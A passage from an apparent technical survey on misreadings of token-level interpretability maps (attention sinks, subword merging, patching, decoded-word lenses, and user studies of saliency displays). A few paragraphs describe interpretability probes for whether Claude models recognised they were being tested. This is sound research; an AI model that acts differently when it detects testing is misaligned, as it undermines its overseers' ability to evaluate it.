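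Even the signed sum of SHAP values depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a classifier raises an alarm only if a text contains both a two-piece word and a one-piece word. All three tokens are necessary, so each gets a SHAP value of 1/3. The sum gives the split word 2/3 and the other word 1/3, although both words are equally necessary. If the method hides and restores the split word as one unit, each word gets 1/2.

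Amara and colleagues propose that SHAP treat the pieces of a word as a single player. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes software that lets the user choose words or phrases as the units before the computation starts. Choosing whole words or phrases also avoids changing only part of a word or name. In the paper's example, replacing only the token "Palm" in the name of a Florida city would produce the name of a city that doesn't exist.

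Larger units also make the computation easier. A text of 10 tokens has 1,024 possible subsets, while one of 20 has over a million. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that finer splitting therefore makes it harder for TokenSHAP, a SHAP method for language models, to find reliable scores with a fixed number of model runs. The paper leaves testing this experimentally to future work.

Splitting also affects the word being predicted. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) computes how earlier words in a story influence the prediction of the next word, using only the first token when that word has several. For "northeastern" in Llama-2-7B, the computed influence would explain why the model predicted "n", which could begin many words.

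### Merging probabilities

Some heat maps colour each word by the probability the model gave it. The probability of a split word is the product of its pieces' probabilities. If "resign" has a probability of 0.10 and "ed" has 0.60 after "resign", then "resigned" has 0.06. The mean, 0.35, is too high because the whole word can't be more probable than its first piece.

The product is still not quite right for most current models, because their tokens carry the space in front of a word rather than the space after it. The probability of "mat" therefore includes the cases in which the model goes on to write "matron". Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, prove that the products for all possible words can then sum to more than 1. They and Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, independently arrived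 at the same correction. For a word $w$ with pieces $s_1,\dots,s_k$ after a context $c$,

$$p(w\mid c)=\prod_{m=1}^{k}p(s_m\mid c,s_1,\dots,s_{m-1})\cdot\frac{P(\text{new word}\mid c,w)}{P(\text{new word}\mid c)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the next token starts a new word after $w$, divided by the same probability before $w$. Suppose that, after "I was a", the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.001 and then "ron" 0.9. Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.001 for "mat" and 0.0009 for "matron", so "mat" seems more likely. If the probability of a new word is 0.05 after "mat", 0.95 after "matron" and 1 before either, the corrected values are 0.00005 for "mat" and 0.000855 for "matron", which makes "matron" about 17 times as likely.

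Without the correction, a heat map of improbable words puts some of the colour one word too far to the right. In "I was a mat in", GPT-2 XL predicts "ron" after "mat", so part of the surprise that belongs to "mat" falls on "in". Oh and Schuler expect the largest errors at the ends of phrases and clauses where the writer has left out punctuation that the model predicts. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two linguistic analyses with the correction, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions stayed the same.

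The same problem affects attribution when it is used to explain why a model chose one word over another. In Italian, "professore" means a male professor and is also the beginning of "professoressa", a female one. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) uses the corrected probabilities to explain how speech-to-text models choose between such forms. The paper criticises the common practice of averaging the pieces or taking their maximum, because the alternatives may have different numbers of tokens.

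### What the software does by default

*Inseq* (2023), which presents an open-source attribution toolkit, calls merging "a fundamental but often overlooked step". By default, the toolkit gives each word the attribution score of whichever token has the largest absolute value, keeping its sign, so a word whose tokens score 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1 gets −0.7. For probabilities, Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) multiply the token values without the correction for spaces.

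The toolkit can also display attention weights, but its default doesn't suit them because it takes the largest value over both rows and columns. For the two invented rows for "resigned", it gives BOS 0.60, "The" 0.05, "minister" 0.25 and "resigned" 0.45, which add up to 1.35 rather than 1. Users can choose the sum or the mean instead, but applying the same function to both rows and columns still doesn't reproduce Clark and colleagues' rule.

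How the software finds words can change the figure even more. By default, Inseq looks for the mark that SentencePiece tokenizers put in front of a word and joins every token without that mark to the word before it. If the text has no such marks, as with GPT-2's tokenizer, Inseq issues a warning and merges nothing until the user sets the right symbol.

A comma has no space in front of it, so the code normally treats it as part of the preceding word. In the sentence about the minister, "resign", "ed" and the comma would become one cell labelled "resigned,". That cell gets 0.08 by the default rule, all from the comma, and 0.17 with the sum. With GPT-2's symbol, a BOS token would merge with a first word that has no space in front, and the sink's 0.70 would appear in the cell for "The". The code also leaves the last piece of the text's final word unmerged. An author can catch these errors by printing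 the merged units next to the original tokens.

*Explaining News Bias Detection* reports another version of this problem. Its procedure sometimes ran two words together, as in "tuesdayquoting", so the researchers added rules to separate them and to strip punctuation.

### Comparing languages

Splitting words into tokens makes maps in different languages hard to compare. If a sentence takes 10 tokens in English and 81 in Hindi, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each English token a weight of 0.10 and each Hindi token 0.012. On the same colour scale, the Hindi map would look almost blank even if the head worked the same way in both languages. Adding up the attention that each word's tokens receive removes much of this difference.

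It is less clear whether splitting also makes explanations less accurate. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested five attribution methods in five languages for faithfulness, meaning how much the highlighted tokens drive the output. The more heavily the multilingual model's tokenizer split the text, the more its explanations differed in faithfulness from those of the monolingual model.

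*ICE* (2026) found no simple relationship across languages between how much the tokenizer splits the text and how well explanations score. For GPT-2, gradient-based explanations scored 66% on Hindi, where the tokenizer expanded the text 8.1 times. They scored only 15.8% on French, where it expanded the text 1.8 times, and *ICE* calls a score that low anti-faithful. *ICE* acknowledges that splitting dilutes the scores of individual tokens, but treats it as one factor among several. This finding and the earlier study's can both be true, because *ICE* compares different languages in one model, while the earlier study compares different models in one language. *ICE* does not rank the languages, because its datasets also differ in content from language to language.

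Merging tokens is harder in languages that don't put spaces between words. In a Chinese sentence, most tokens have no mark for a preceding space, so Inseq's default would join nearly the whole sentence into a single word. The author then needs a separate program to find the word boundaries, and the figure also depends on where that program places them.

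## Attribution, patching and decoded-word maps

The first token, delimiters and subword pieces also affect heat maps that don't plot attention, but often differently. The BOS column can be the darkest part of an attention map and blank in a patching map of the same text. A comma that an author might hide in an attention map can be the most informative position in a map of decoded words.

### Attribution maps

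Many methods for computing attribution scores use gradients. They take the slope of a chosen output, such as the model's score for the answer "guilty", with respect to each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. Integrated gradients, a common method of this kind, adds up the slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

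$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)\,dt$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $f$ is the output. The scores of all the tokens sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

Special tokens are inputs too, so they get a share of this total. Suppose the output is 4.0 for the full text and −2.0 when every embedding is zero. The tokens' scores then sum to 6.0, but part of that is the effect of having a BOS token and a chat template, which would be much the same for any text. The usual remedy is a baseline that keeps the special tokens and blanks only the words. For a special token, $x_i-x'_i$ is then zero, and so is its score. If the output for this baseline is 1.0, the words' scores sum to 3.0. This is better than deleting the special tokens' columns afterwards, because the remaining scores still sum to the difference the words make to the output. However, the map can no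 longer show whether the template matters.

In an attribution map with layers on one axis, the gradient at the final layer's output is zero everywhere except the last position, because only that position can still affect the prediction. In a chat model that position is normally a template marker, so a template column can be expected to dominate the map's last layers for every prompt.

Perturbation methods delete or replace a token and record how much the output changes. For BOS, this mostly measures how well the model works without a BOS token. Barbero and colleagues' models predicted text far worse without it, while Llama-3.1-8B kept most of its sinks. The BOS cell may therefore be the darkest in one model's map and pale in another's. A very high BOS score can also make the other cells too pale to read. If deleting BOS changes the output by 6.0 and deleting "fraud" changes it by 1.2, a colour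 scale that runs up to the largest score gives "fraud" only a fifth of the full intensity.

In models without a BOS token, such as Qwen3-4B, the sink forms on the first word. If the experimenter deletes that word, the sink should move to the second word, whose vector in the middle layers should then retain little information about which word it is. The first word's score would therefore include the effect of losing information about the second word. Starting the text with the same line break in every run should prevent this, because the sink then stays on the line break.

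Deleting one piece at a time can make an important word look irrelevant. Suppose a tokenizer splits a name into two pieces and the model can recover the name from either one. Deleting either piece alone doesn't change the answer, so both cells are blank, even though deleting the whole name would change it. No rule for merging the two blank cells can correct this afterwards, so the experimenter has to delete the name as a unit.

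### Patching maps

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a form of activation patching called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its vectors. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, which usually made the model lose the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one vector $h_i^{(l)}$, at position $i$ and layer $l$, to its value from the clean run. The cell contains the indirect effect, which is the probability of the right answer $o$ that this restores:

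$$\mathrm{IE}_{i,l}=P\big(o\mid\text{noise},\ h_i^{(l)}\ \text{restored}\big)-P(o\mid\text{noise})$$

Under a causal mask, the noise can't reach any token before the subject. The vectors there are identical in all three runs, so restoring them has no effect and their cells are exactly zero. This makes the BOS column blank, but it doesn't mean the model could do without BOS. If the experimenter set the BOS vector to zero instead, many heads would lose their sink, and predictions would probably suffer everywhere, making the column dark.

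When the subject opens the prompt and no BOS token precedes it, the noise alters the first token, which is the attention sink. That token probably remains a sink, since this role depends mainly on its position. Comparing the length of its vector in the clean and noisy runs would test this.

The corner of the map for the last token and the final layer is also dark by construction. The model makes its prediction from the vector at that position, so restoring it restores the whole answer. Meng and colleagues call the strong effects in this corner unsurprising. In a chat model, this corner would again be labeled with a template marker.

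Their new finding was an earlier site, at the last token of the subject. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15 of the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

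Restoring a vector also changes everything computed from it, so a dark cell doesn't show that the model retrieves the fact at that exact layer. Meng and colleagues tested this by freezing the feed-forward networks at the subject token in their noisy state. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, so that effect had depended on the feed-forward networks above them. Freezing attention did not remove the effect.

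### Grouping positions by role

Prompts have different lengths, and tokenizers split their subjects into different numbers of pieces. Position 5 may be the end of a name in one prompt and a preposition in another, so averaging by position would mix unrelated tokens. Meng and colleagues instead averaged by role, for example over the last subject token of every prompt. This makes prompts comparable but hides some detail.

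An average doesn't show how many prompts follow the pattern. The 8.7 points could come from similar effects in all 1,000 facts, or from effects of 87 points in 100 facts and none in the other 900. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the experiment and found that many individual facts lacked the distinct early and late sites, and that the average pattern was less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported. Meng and colleagues had plotted 95% confidence intervals, but an interval around a mean doesn't show whether individual prompts resemble the mean. Placing a few randomly chosen single-prompt maps next to the average would help show how much prompts differ.

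Grouping can also hide the effect of splitting words. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) applied causal tracing to GPT-J and found a strong attention effect at the last subject token in the earliest layers. The paper suggests that this reflects the model recognising a multi-token name, since a further test with attention frozen indicated that attention was not important for recalling the fact. A dark cell in the low layers of the "last subject token" row may therefore reflect assembling the name more than knowledge about it. Plotting one-token and longer names separately would test this, because a one-token name does not need to be assembled.

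Averaging over a broad token role can hide the effect of a delimiter. Suppose a figure groups the ten tokens between the subject and the end of the prompt into one role. If restoring the comma recovers 6 points and restoring the others recovers nothing, the average for the role is 0.6. This kind of averaging could have hidden the commas that stored sentiment in Pythia-2.8B. Delimiters should have their own role if they might matter.

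### Decoded-word maps

The simplest way to decode a vector into words is the logit lens. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the model's final step, which normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a successor called the Jacobian lens:

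$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the final vectors at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix in the formula gives the logit lens. The tuned lens trains a separate conversion for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

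Under a causal mask, BOS has the same vector in every text, so its column always decodes to the same words. Without a BOS token, the first word's column has a similar problem in the middle layers, because the massive activation dominates its vector. Leaving the first column out of the figure is a simple fix. Excluding the first positions when fitting the lens seems to matter less. Gurnee and colleagues tried excluding them, as well as positions with unusually long vectors, and found no meaningful improvement. A likely reason is that they averaged slopes, which don't grow in proportion to the vector's length.

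The choice of lens makes a large difference at delimiters. Gurnee and colleagues tested how often each lens recovered a concept that the model must work out but does not write next. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing in the two tasks where they read the vector at a full stop or a newline. It had learned to show the next token, which after a newline in a poem was often whitespace. The Jacobian lens could show the planned rhyme at the newline.

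A more elaborate method, the oracle lens, decodes vectors into short phrases. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it decoded most tokens' vectors into likely continuations of the text, but it often decoded those at full stops, newlines and closing tags into comments on the situation. Before the last line of a faulty program, for example, the lens produced the error message the program would cause, although the model's own continuation was the next line of code. The lens's training did not distinguish delimiters from other tokens, so the difference probably comes from the vectors. Gurnee and colleagues describe this pattern mainly through examples, but it is a good reason to show delimiters by default in a decoded-word map.

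Subword pieces can appear both as labels on the token axis and as decoded words in the cells. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence containing "crookedly" while thinking about citrus fruits, the column for "ook" decoded to "orange" over a range of layers, then to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Sonnet 4.5's final layers generally show the next token, so a column inside a split word will often end with the word's next piece.

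The Jacobian lens can show only single tokens in a map's cells, so it showed "black" where the model was representing "blackmail", and "phot" for "photosynthesis". A reader could easily take "black" for a colour. The lens recovered longer words much less often, and averaging the scores of a word's pieces didn't help.

Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that lead up to the word but stop before it. The researchers averaged the model's vectors at the ends of these passages, subtracted the average for other words and corrected for directions in which the vectors generally vary strongly. The lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. It sometimes jumped ahead to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The researchers also removed from the vocabulary a small set of words that ranked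 high in many texts where they were irrelevant. Such a word would fill its heat map with colour whatever the text was about, much as an attention sink does.

Capital letters and word endings can also divide a concept among several tokens. For one concept, the top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and "limit". A keyword map that tracks only one of them may understate the concept, but adding related tokens makes false matches more likely. Gurnee and colleagues used a list of 28 tokens to look for signs that Sonnet 4.5 had detected that it was being tested. The list included word pieces such as "fak", "hypoth" and "experi", as well as "bench", which could be the start of "benchmark" or the word for a seat.

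### A keyword map from 2026

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' keyword-by-position maps, every column is a comma. They gave the model lists of 80 words in four blocks of 20, with each block drawn from one category. Each row is a word from the list, and the colour shows the probability that the word is among the top 25 tokens of the Jacobian lens at that comma.

The words of a category appear together at the start of their block, stay until its end, and disappear within a few words of the next block. They include words the model has not read yet. Gurnee and colleagues therefore conclude that the model was representing the category, not recalling each word, and that old words drop out because a new category arrives. The unread words make this conclusion convincing, because the row for "shark" alone might suggest that the model retained that word for the rest of the block.

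Reading only at commas leaves out BOS and the template, and it gives every column the same input token. Differences between columns must then come from the preceding text or the position. The map can't properly show words made of several tokens, because the Jacobian lens doesn't give them a rank.

The figure also combines layers, so each comma appears to hold more words than it does at any one layer. A word counts as present if it reaches the top 25 in any sampled layer between 38% and 92% of the model's depth. That range covers about 14 of the 25 layers the researchers sampled, so up to 350 different tokens could count as present at one comma. In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were present by this rule, but only one or two were present at a single layer.

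The list map shows what the lens can decode, which is not always what the model uses. In another experiment, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model was naming a passage's language or continuing the passage. Replacing the Spanish direction with the French one changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues had stronger evidence for a keyword map of the sum (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5. At the last token, 21 topped the ranking first, then 42, then 49 in the last layers. In patching experiments, they found that the model used these values at the same depths.

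### Feature and probe maps

Researchers usually find the features for a feature map with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a few directions at a time. A probe map uses a direction learned from labelled examples. In both maps, each cell's value depends on the dot product of a learned direction $w$ and the token's vector $h$.

This makes the first token an outlier in many such maps. If a probe for GPT-2 small has a weight of 0.01 on coordinate 447, where the massive activation is, that coordinate adds about 30 to the first token's score but about 0.3 to the others. Dividing each vector by its length doesn't solve the problem, because the first token's score then depends almost entirely on the probe's weight for coordinate 447 and is nearly the same in every text.

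The extreme length of the BOS vector also distorts the training of a sparse autoencoder, which minimises squared error. If a text has one vector of length 3,000 and 127 of length 60, the long one makes up 95% of the total squared length. Researchers therefore often exclude BOS from training. But an autoencoder trained without such vectors can give arbitrary values for them, so the figure should mark the BOS cell as not evaluated. Leaving it white would suggest that the feature is inactive. Other sinks can have massive activations too, so checking the length of every vector is safer than excluding only BOS.

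When a feature map is dark at a newline or other delimiter, the feature may be working correctly, because some features represent formatting. Gurnee and colleagues found features for markdown headings, for the first digit of a page range in a citation, and for the loop variable in a type of program. Such low-level features were typical of the large group that did not match any small set of words in the lens. When a word is split, a feature that represents the whole word will probably be strongest at the last piece, so a pale first piece is not evidence that the model missed the word.

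### Which remedies carry over

Most remedies for attention maps rely on the fact that attention weights are shares of a fixed total. The other maps need different treatment.

| Map | First column | Rescaling the rest to sum to 1 | Word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Report its share | Possible, if the caption gives the share removed | Add up the weights received |
| Attribution | Keep special tokens fixed in the baseline | No, it loses the size of the effect | Add signed scores, or treat the word as one unit |
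| Patching | Blank when both runs share the same start | No | Patch all the pieces together |
| Decoded words | Leave out | No | Use a lens for whole words |
| Features and probes | Mark as not evaluated | No | Use the last piece |

Adding the patching effects of a word's subword pieces can count the same information twice. If restoring either piece of a name alone recovers the answer, the sum is twice the effect of restoring both together.

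Comparing with a baseline works for every kind of map. For attention, the baseline can be the same column in unrelated texts. For decoded words, it can also be unrelated words in the same cell. Gurnee and colleagues used unrelated words to measure whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested. They took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the lens and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". The subtraction keeps a cell in which all words score high from counting as a sign of recognition.

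They calculated this score at the start of the model's turns in test conversations, so that every reading came from the same place in the template. A separate method, which turns vectors into written descriptions, had flagged some of these positions as showing awareness of a test. In a sample of positions, a flagged one scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. Agreement between two interpretability methods is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer, but it shows that the score isn't just an effect of the template token.

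## How readers mistake these patterns for meaning

In user studies, readers judged words of the same shade to be more or less important depending on the length of the word, the other colours in the sentence and which words they expected to influence the model. These studies used whole words and mostly laypeople, so applying the findings to sinks, delimiters and subword pieces takes some inference.

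### Rating coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. Every word had a red background, which was deeper for words with more influence on a model judging the review's sentiment. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

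The colours were in fact chosen at random for each participant, so over many ratings long words were no darker than short ones. If participants rated long words higher, the colours could not be the reason.

No rating was simply right or wrong, because a shade of red has no correct number between 1 and 7. Schuff and colleagues instead estimated how much each factor shifted the ratings, using a generalised additive mixed model. It assumes that a participant forms an unobserved impression $z$ of a word's importance, which is a sum of separate influences:

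$$z=f_1(\text{colour})+f_2(\text{word length})+f_3(\text{sentence length})+\dots+u$$

Each $f$ is a curve fitted to the data. It can bend, so the model can detect ratings that rise and then fall. A factor that makes no difference gets a flat curve. The term $u$ accounts for participants who rate everything highly and for sentences that tend to get high ratings. The model also estimates the cut-off points that turn $z$ into a rating.

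Suppose an impression between 0 and 1 becomes a rating of 4, and one between 1 and 2 becomes a 5. Two words are the same shade of red, which adds 0.8 to the impression of each. If having three letters subtracts 0.2 and having eight adds 0.3, the short word's impression is 0.6 and it gets a 4, while the long word's is 1.1 and it gets a 5.

### What changed the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants mostly understood the display. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer words looked more important because they had a larger coloured area, but they can't fully explain the fall.

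Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings than other words of the same shade. Participants seem to have partly answered the easier question of which words they would have used themselves. One participant commented that they gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

Participants also judged colours relative to the rest of the sentence. A word's rating tended to fall if other words were darker, even when its own shade stayed the same. One participant said they rated "Absolutely" by its place among the four shades they could see. Another mistook a very pale surname's low score for no score at all, writing that the model "probably didn't even notice" the name.

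Schuff and colleagues repeated the study in German with 25 people, 3,750 ratings and a supposed fact-checking model. Word length affected the ratings again, although they levelled off at about 15 characters, perhaps because German words are longer. Capitalised words also got higher ratings. A third study used integrated gradients from a real sentiment model and collected 9,000 ratings from 60 people. Only 3,000 of these were for the ordinary heat map, because each participant also rated two alternative displays.

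### The effect of neighbouring words

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether how people rate a word depends on the colours of the words next to it. They used 150 Wikipedia sentences and 100 participants, of whom 64 saw random colours and 36 saw SHAP values from a real model. They counted two adjacent words as a phrase if they formed a grammatical unit and often occurred together, as in "New York".

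When the colours were random, the rating of a medium-shaded word shifted towards the colour of the word to its left if both were in the same phrase. For example, a dark "New" could make "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect on either side, so a dark one made the word seem less important.

With SHAP values, the only statistically significant effect came from right neighbours in the same phrase. They pulled ratings of pale words towards their own colour and pushed ratings of medium words away from it. Neighbours probably influence readers, but the two experiments gave conflicting results about which side matters. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on each other. They claim only to have shown that neighbours have some influence.

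The table shows which other factors had a significant effect in the five experiments.

| Factor | English reviews, random | German, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank of the colour in the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
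| How far the participant had got | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Word length is the most reliable of these effects. The effect of rank is less consistent, but it appeared in both experiments that used scores from a real model. Those scores are the closest to what readers of published figures see.

### Bars, preferences and accuracy

In one of the alternative displays in their third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the colours with a bar chart in which every word had the same width. The word-length effect disappeared but the rank effect remained, although the researchers had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to reduce it. Participants seem to have compared the bars with each other, just as they had compared the shades.

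However, readers may not like bars. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 article abstracts each, with words marked according to a model's attention weights. For systematic reviews, the experts gave background colour an average helpfulness of 2.58 out of 5 and bars 1.75. They also found bars the most frustrating display. This is consistent with the earlier result, because a display can be accurate and still feel unhelpful. With only five readers, the study is weak evidence about experts in general.

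In a larger study, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written explanations of why a model had called a review fake. Participants favoured the written version for understandability, with an average score of 1.31 on a scale from −2 to 2. Several found the highlighting arbitrary or hard to follow. But a language model had written the explanations to match the way people judge reviews, so they could be easy to understand and still be wrong about the classifier.

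Readers' confidence is also an imperfect guide to their understanding. Lincroft and colleagues had 61 non-experts learn about language models either from grids of decoded words or from another interactive tool. The grid group answered 57% of the test questions correctly and the other group 67%, but both rated their own understanding about equally, at 3.45 and 3.30 out of 5. The difference in test scores was inconclusive. The questions were also about how language models work in general, so the study didn't measure how well people read a particular grid.

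### Researchers as readers

No published study seems to measure how accurately researchers read token maps, and the indirect evidence gives reason to doubt their accuracy. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), early visualisation researchers treated attention weights as direct explanations of a model's decisions, partly because the patterns were intuitive and seemed to follow linguistic structure. Later critics showed that this assumption fails.

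Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) looked for relations such as the one between "dog" and "Labradoodle" in attention maps. As a check, they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. Their paper, *LLMs Explain't*, attributes this to the way a transformer mixes information between positions, so that a vector in a deep layer no longer corresponds to one word. Sinks and heads that favour nearby positions probably also contribute, because they can produce patterns without meaningful text.

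Abdelhalim and colleagues report no measure of how structured the maps looked and no judgements from other readers. In a more convincing test, researchers would try to pick out the real maps from an unlabelled mix of real and shuffled ones.

### What this implies for token maps

The experiments suggest three problems with token maps, though nobody seems to have tested any of them directly.

First, a sink probably makes every other token look less important than it would without the sink. In the row for "fraud" from the sentence about the minister, BOS has a weight of 0.70. If the colour scale runs from 0 to 0.70, the comma at 0.08 gets 11% of the full intensity and "resign" at 0.04 gets 6%. If BOS were left out and the scale ended at 0.08, they would get 100% and 50%. With BOS included, readers who mistake very pale cells for empty ones would miss most of the sentence. The rank effect suggests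 that a dark BOS cell could also make readers rate the other tokens as less important even if their shades stayed the same. However, the random colours in the experiments were spread evenly over the scale, so the results are little evidence of how readers respond when one cell dominates.

Second, the pieces of a split word are even more closely connected than neighbouring words like "New" and "York". A dark "resign" could make "ed" seem more or less important, and the results of the two neighbour experiments are too inconsistent to predict which. In highlighted text, a two-letter piece may also look less important than a longer piece of the same shade because its coloured area is smaller. A grid with equal cells should remove most of that effect, as the bar chart did. But a split word then fills several cells, and it is unclear whether readers add them up, average them or notice only the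 darkest.

Third, readers may discount punctuation that matters. The comment about the red full stop is a clear example, but the wider evidence is mixed. In the statistical model for the English study, grammatical role, with punctuation as one of the categories, had no significant effect. Role did have an effect in the German study, but participants rated some kinds of words above punctuation and others below it. The word-length curve may have absorbed part of any punctuation effect, since most punctuation marks are a single character. Discounting punctuation would mislead readers most in a case like Pythia-2.8B, where commas stored the sentiment of the preceding words.

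### Typical false readings

The table lists mistakes a reader could easily make with a single attention map. They follow from how such maps arise, and the user studies above did not test for them.

| False reading | What can produce the pattern |
|---|---|
| The model relies on the opening word. | Without a BOS token, the sink forms on the first word. |
| This head is working hard on the first token. | A dormant head gives the sink nearly all its weight and adds almost nothing. |
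| Early words matter more than late ones. | The causal mask leaves more rows that can attend to early tokens. |
| The model stops at the comma to sum up the clause. | Heads with nothing to pass on often attend to delimiters. |
| The comma is dark by default, so it can't matter. | Some delimiters carry information about the text before them. |
| The model is considering who is speaking. | The word "user" can be part of the chat template and appear in every prompt. |
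| The model connects these two words. | A head in a low layer is joining two pieces of one word. |
| The model hardly notices this name. | The tokenizer has divided the name, and each piece gets only part of the weight. |

The two readings of the comma are opposites. Readers who know about sinks can still make mistakes, because they may dismiss every dark delimiter as a sink.

Subword pieces are especially misleading when a piece is also a word. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model uses patients' sex to decide who needs urgent care, and the tokenizer splits "hernia" into "her" and "nia". A dark "her" in the map looks like evidence that it does. The reader has to check the neighbouring label to see that "her" is not a pronoun here.

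### False readings of comparisons

Placing two maps side by side can make these mistakes more convincing, because the difference between the maps looks like the result of an experiment. Suppose an auditor gives a model two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. One name is a single token with a weight of 0.12. The other is three tokens with a weight of 0.04 each. The second name looks much paler on the same colour scale, so the auditor may conclude that the model pays less attention to that applicant, even though both names receive a total weight of 0.12. Tokenizers tend to split rare names, so this mistake would affect some groups more than others.

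A change in word order can create a similar illusion. Suppose a researcher studying politeness compares "Please summarise the report" with "Summarise the report, please" in a model that forms its sink on the first word. "Please" is dark in the first map and "Summarise" is dark in the second because each comes first, and any other opening word would probably be dark too. A reader who compares only the word "please", which is pale in the second map, could wrongly conclude that the model responds more strongly to politeness at the start of a request.

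Punctuation can also change how prominent the words look. If a head gives BOS 0.70 and each comma 0.08, the words share 0.22 in a sentence with one comma but only 0.06 in a version with three. The extra commas have only given the head more places to put its surplus weight, but a reader might say that the rewritten sentence draws attention away from its main claim. Real heads are less regular, but the weights in a row always sum to 1, so more weight on punctuation leaves less for the words.

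Differences between attribution maps may come from the attribution method. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared attribution methods on artificial datasets, including one built around full stops and commas. The methods differed in which words, punctuation marks and positions they most often ranked first. If one figure uses integrated gradients and another uses SHAP, a full stop that is dark in only one of them may reflect the method rather than the model.

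Readers are also likely to apply these doubts selectively. In the English study, words with strong sentiment got higher ratings whatever their colour, which suggests that people accept a map more readily where it matches what they expect. Someone who expects a model to use the word "fraud" may take a dark "fraud" as confirmation and dismiss an equally dark comma as an artefact. Both cells could come from the same head, and the reader would need the same evidence to interpret either one.

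## Hiding, renormalising and recolouring columns

Authors often deal with a dark first column by removing it, rescaling the other cells or changing the colours. These steps alter only the display, not the model's computation, but they affect which cells a reader can compare. Removing the column and then rescaling every row to sum to 1 is the riskiest, because it can make a dormant head look more focused than an active one.

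### Dropping the column

The simplest change is to leave out the sink's column and plot the remaining weights as they are. In the row for "fraud" from the sentence about the minister, this removes BOS's 0.70 and leaves cells that sum to 0.30. Every number still shown is a weight the head used, and a row with nearly all its weight on the sink stays pale. But a reader who sees only colours can't tell how much weight was removed.

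Dropping the column can also change what a summary figure measures. Vig and Belinkov, who excluded the first token from their analysis of GPT-2 small, plotted how much of each head's attention comes from each part of speech. With the first column in place, every row sums to 1, so this share would simply equal the part of speech's frequency in the text. Without it, row $i$ sums to $1-m_i$, where $m_i$ is the weight removed, and the share that comes from a group of tokens $G$ is

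$$\frac{\sum_{i\in G}(1-m_i)}{\sum_i(1-m_i)}$$

The result depends only on how much attention each row puts on the first token. Suppose that 10% of tokens are punctuation marks and put 0.50 of their attention on the first token, while all other tokens put 0.95 there. Punctuation then accounts for 53% of the remaining attention. As Vig and Belinkov point out, the shares are therefore close to the plain frequencies in the lowest layers, where heads put little weight on the first token. They also found that the ten heads with the most attention coming from punctuation were all in the last six layers. By the formula, punctuation marks in these heads put unusually little attention on the first token compared with other tokens, so the finding, though useful, describes the column they removed.

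If the text has no BOS token, dropping the first column also removes a real word. Adding a BOS token before running the model can avoid this, because the sink should then fall on BOS, and dropping that column removes no words. A demo for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, adds BOS to GPT-2's input because "the first token is treated weirdly", although it notes that GPT-2 was not trained this way.

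### Renormalising the rest

Many authors go one step further and divide the remaining weights by their sum:

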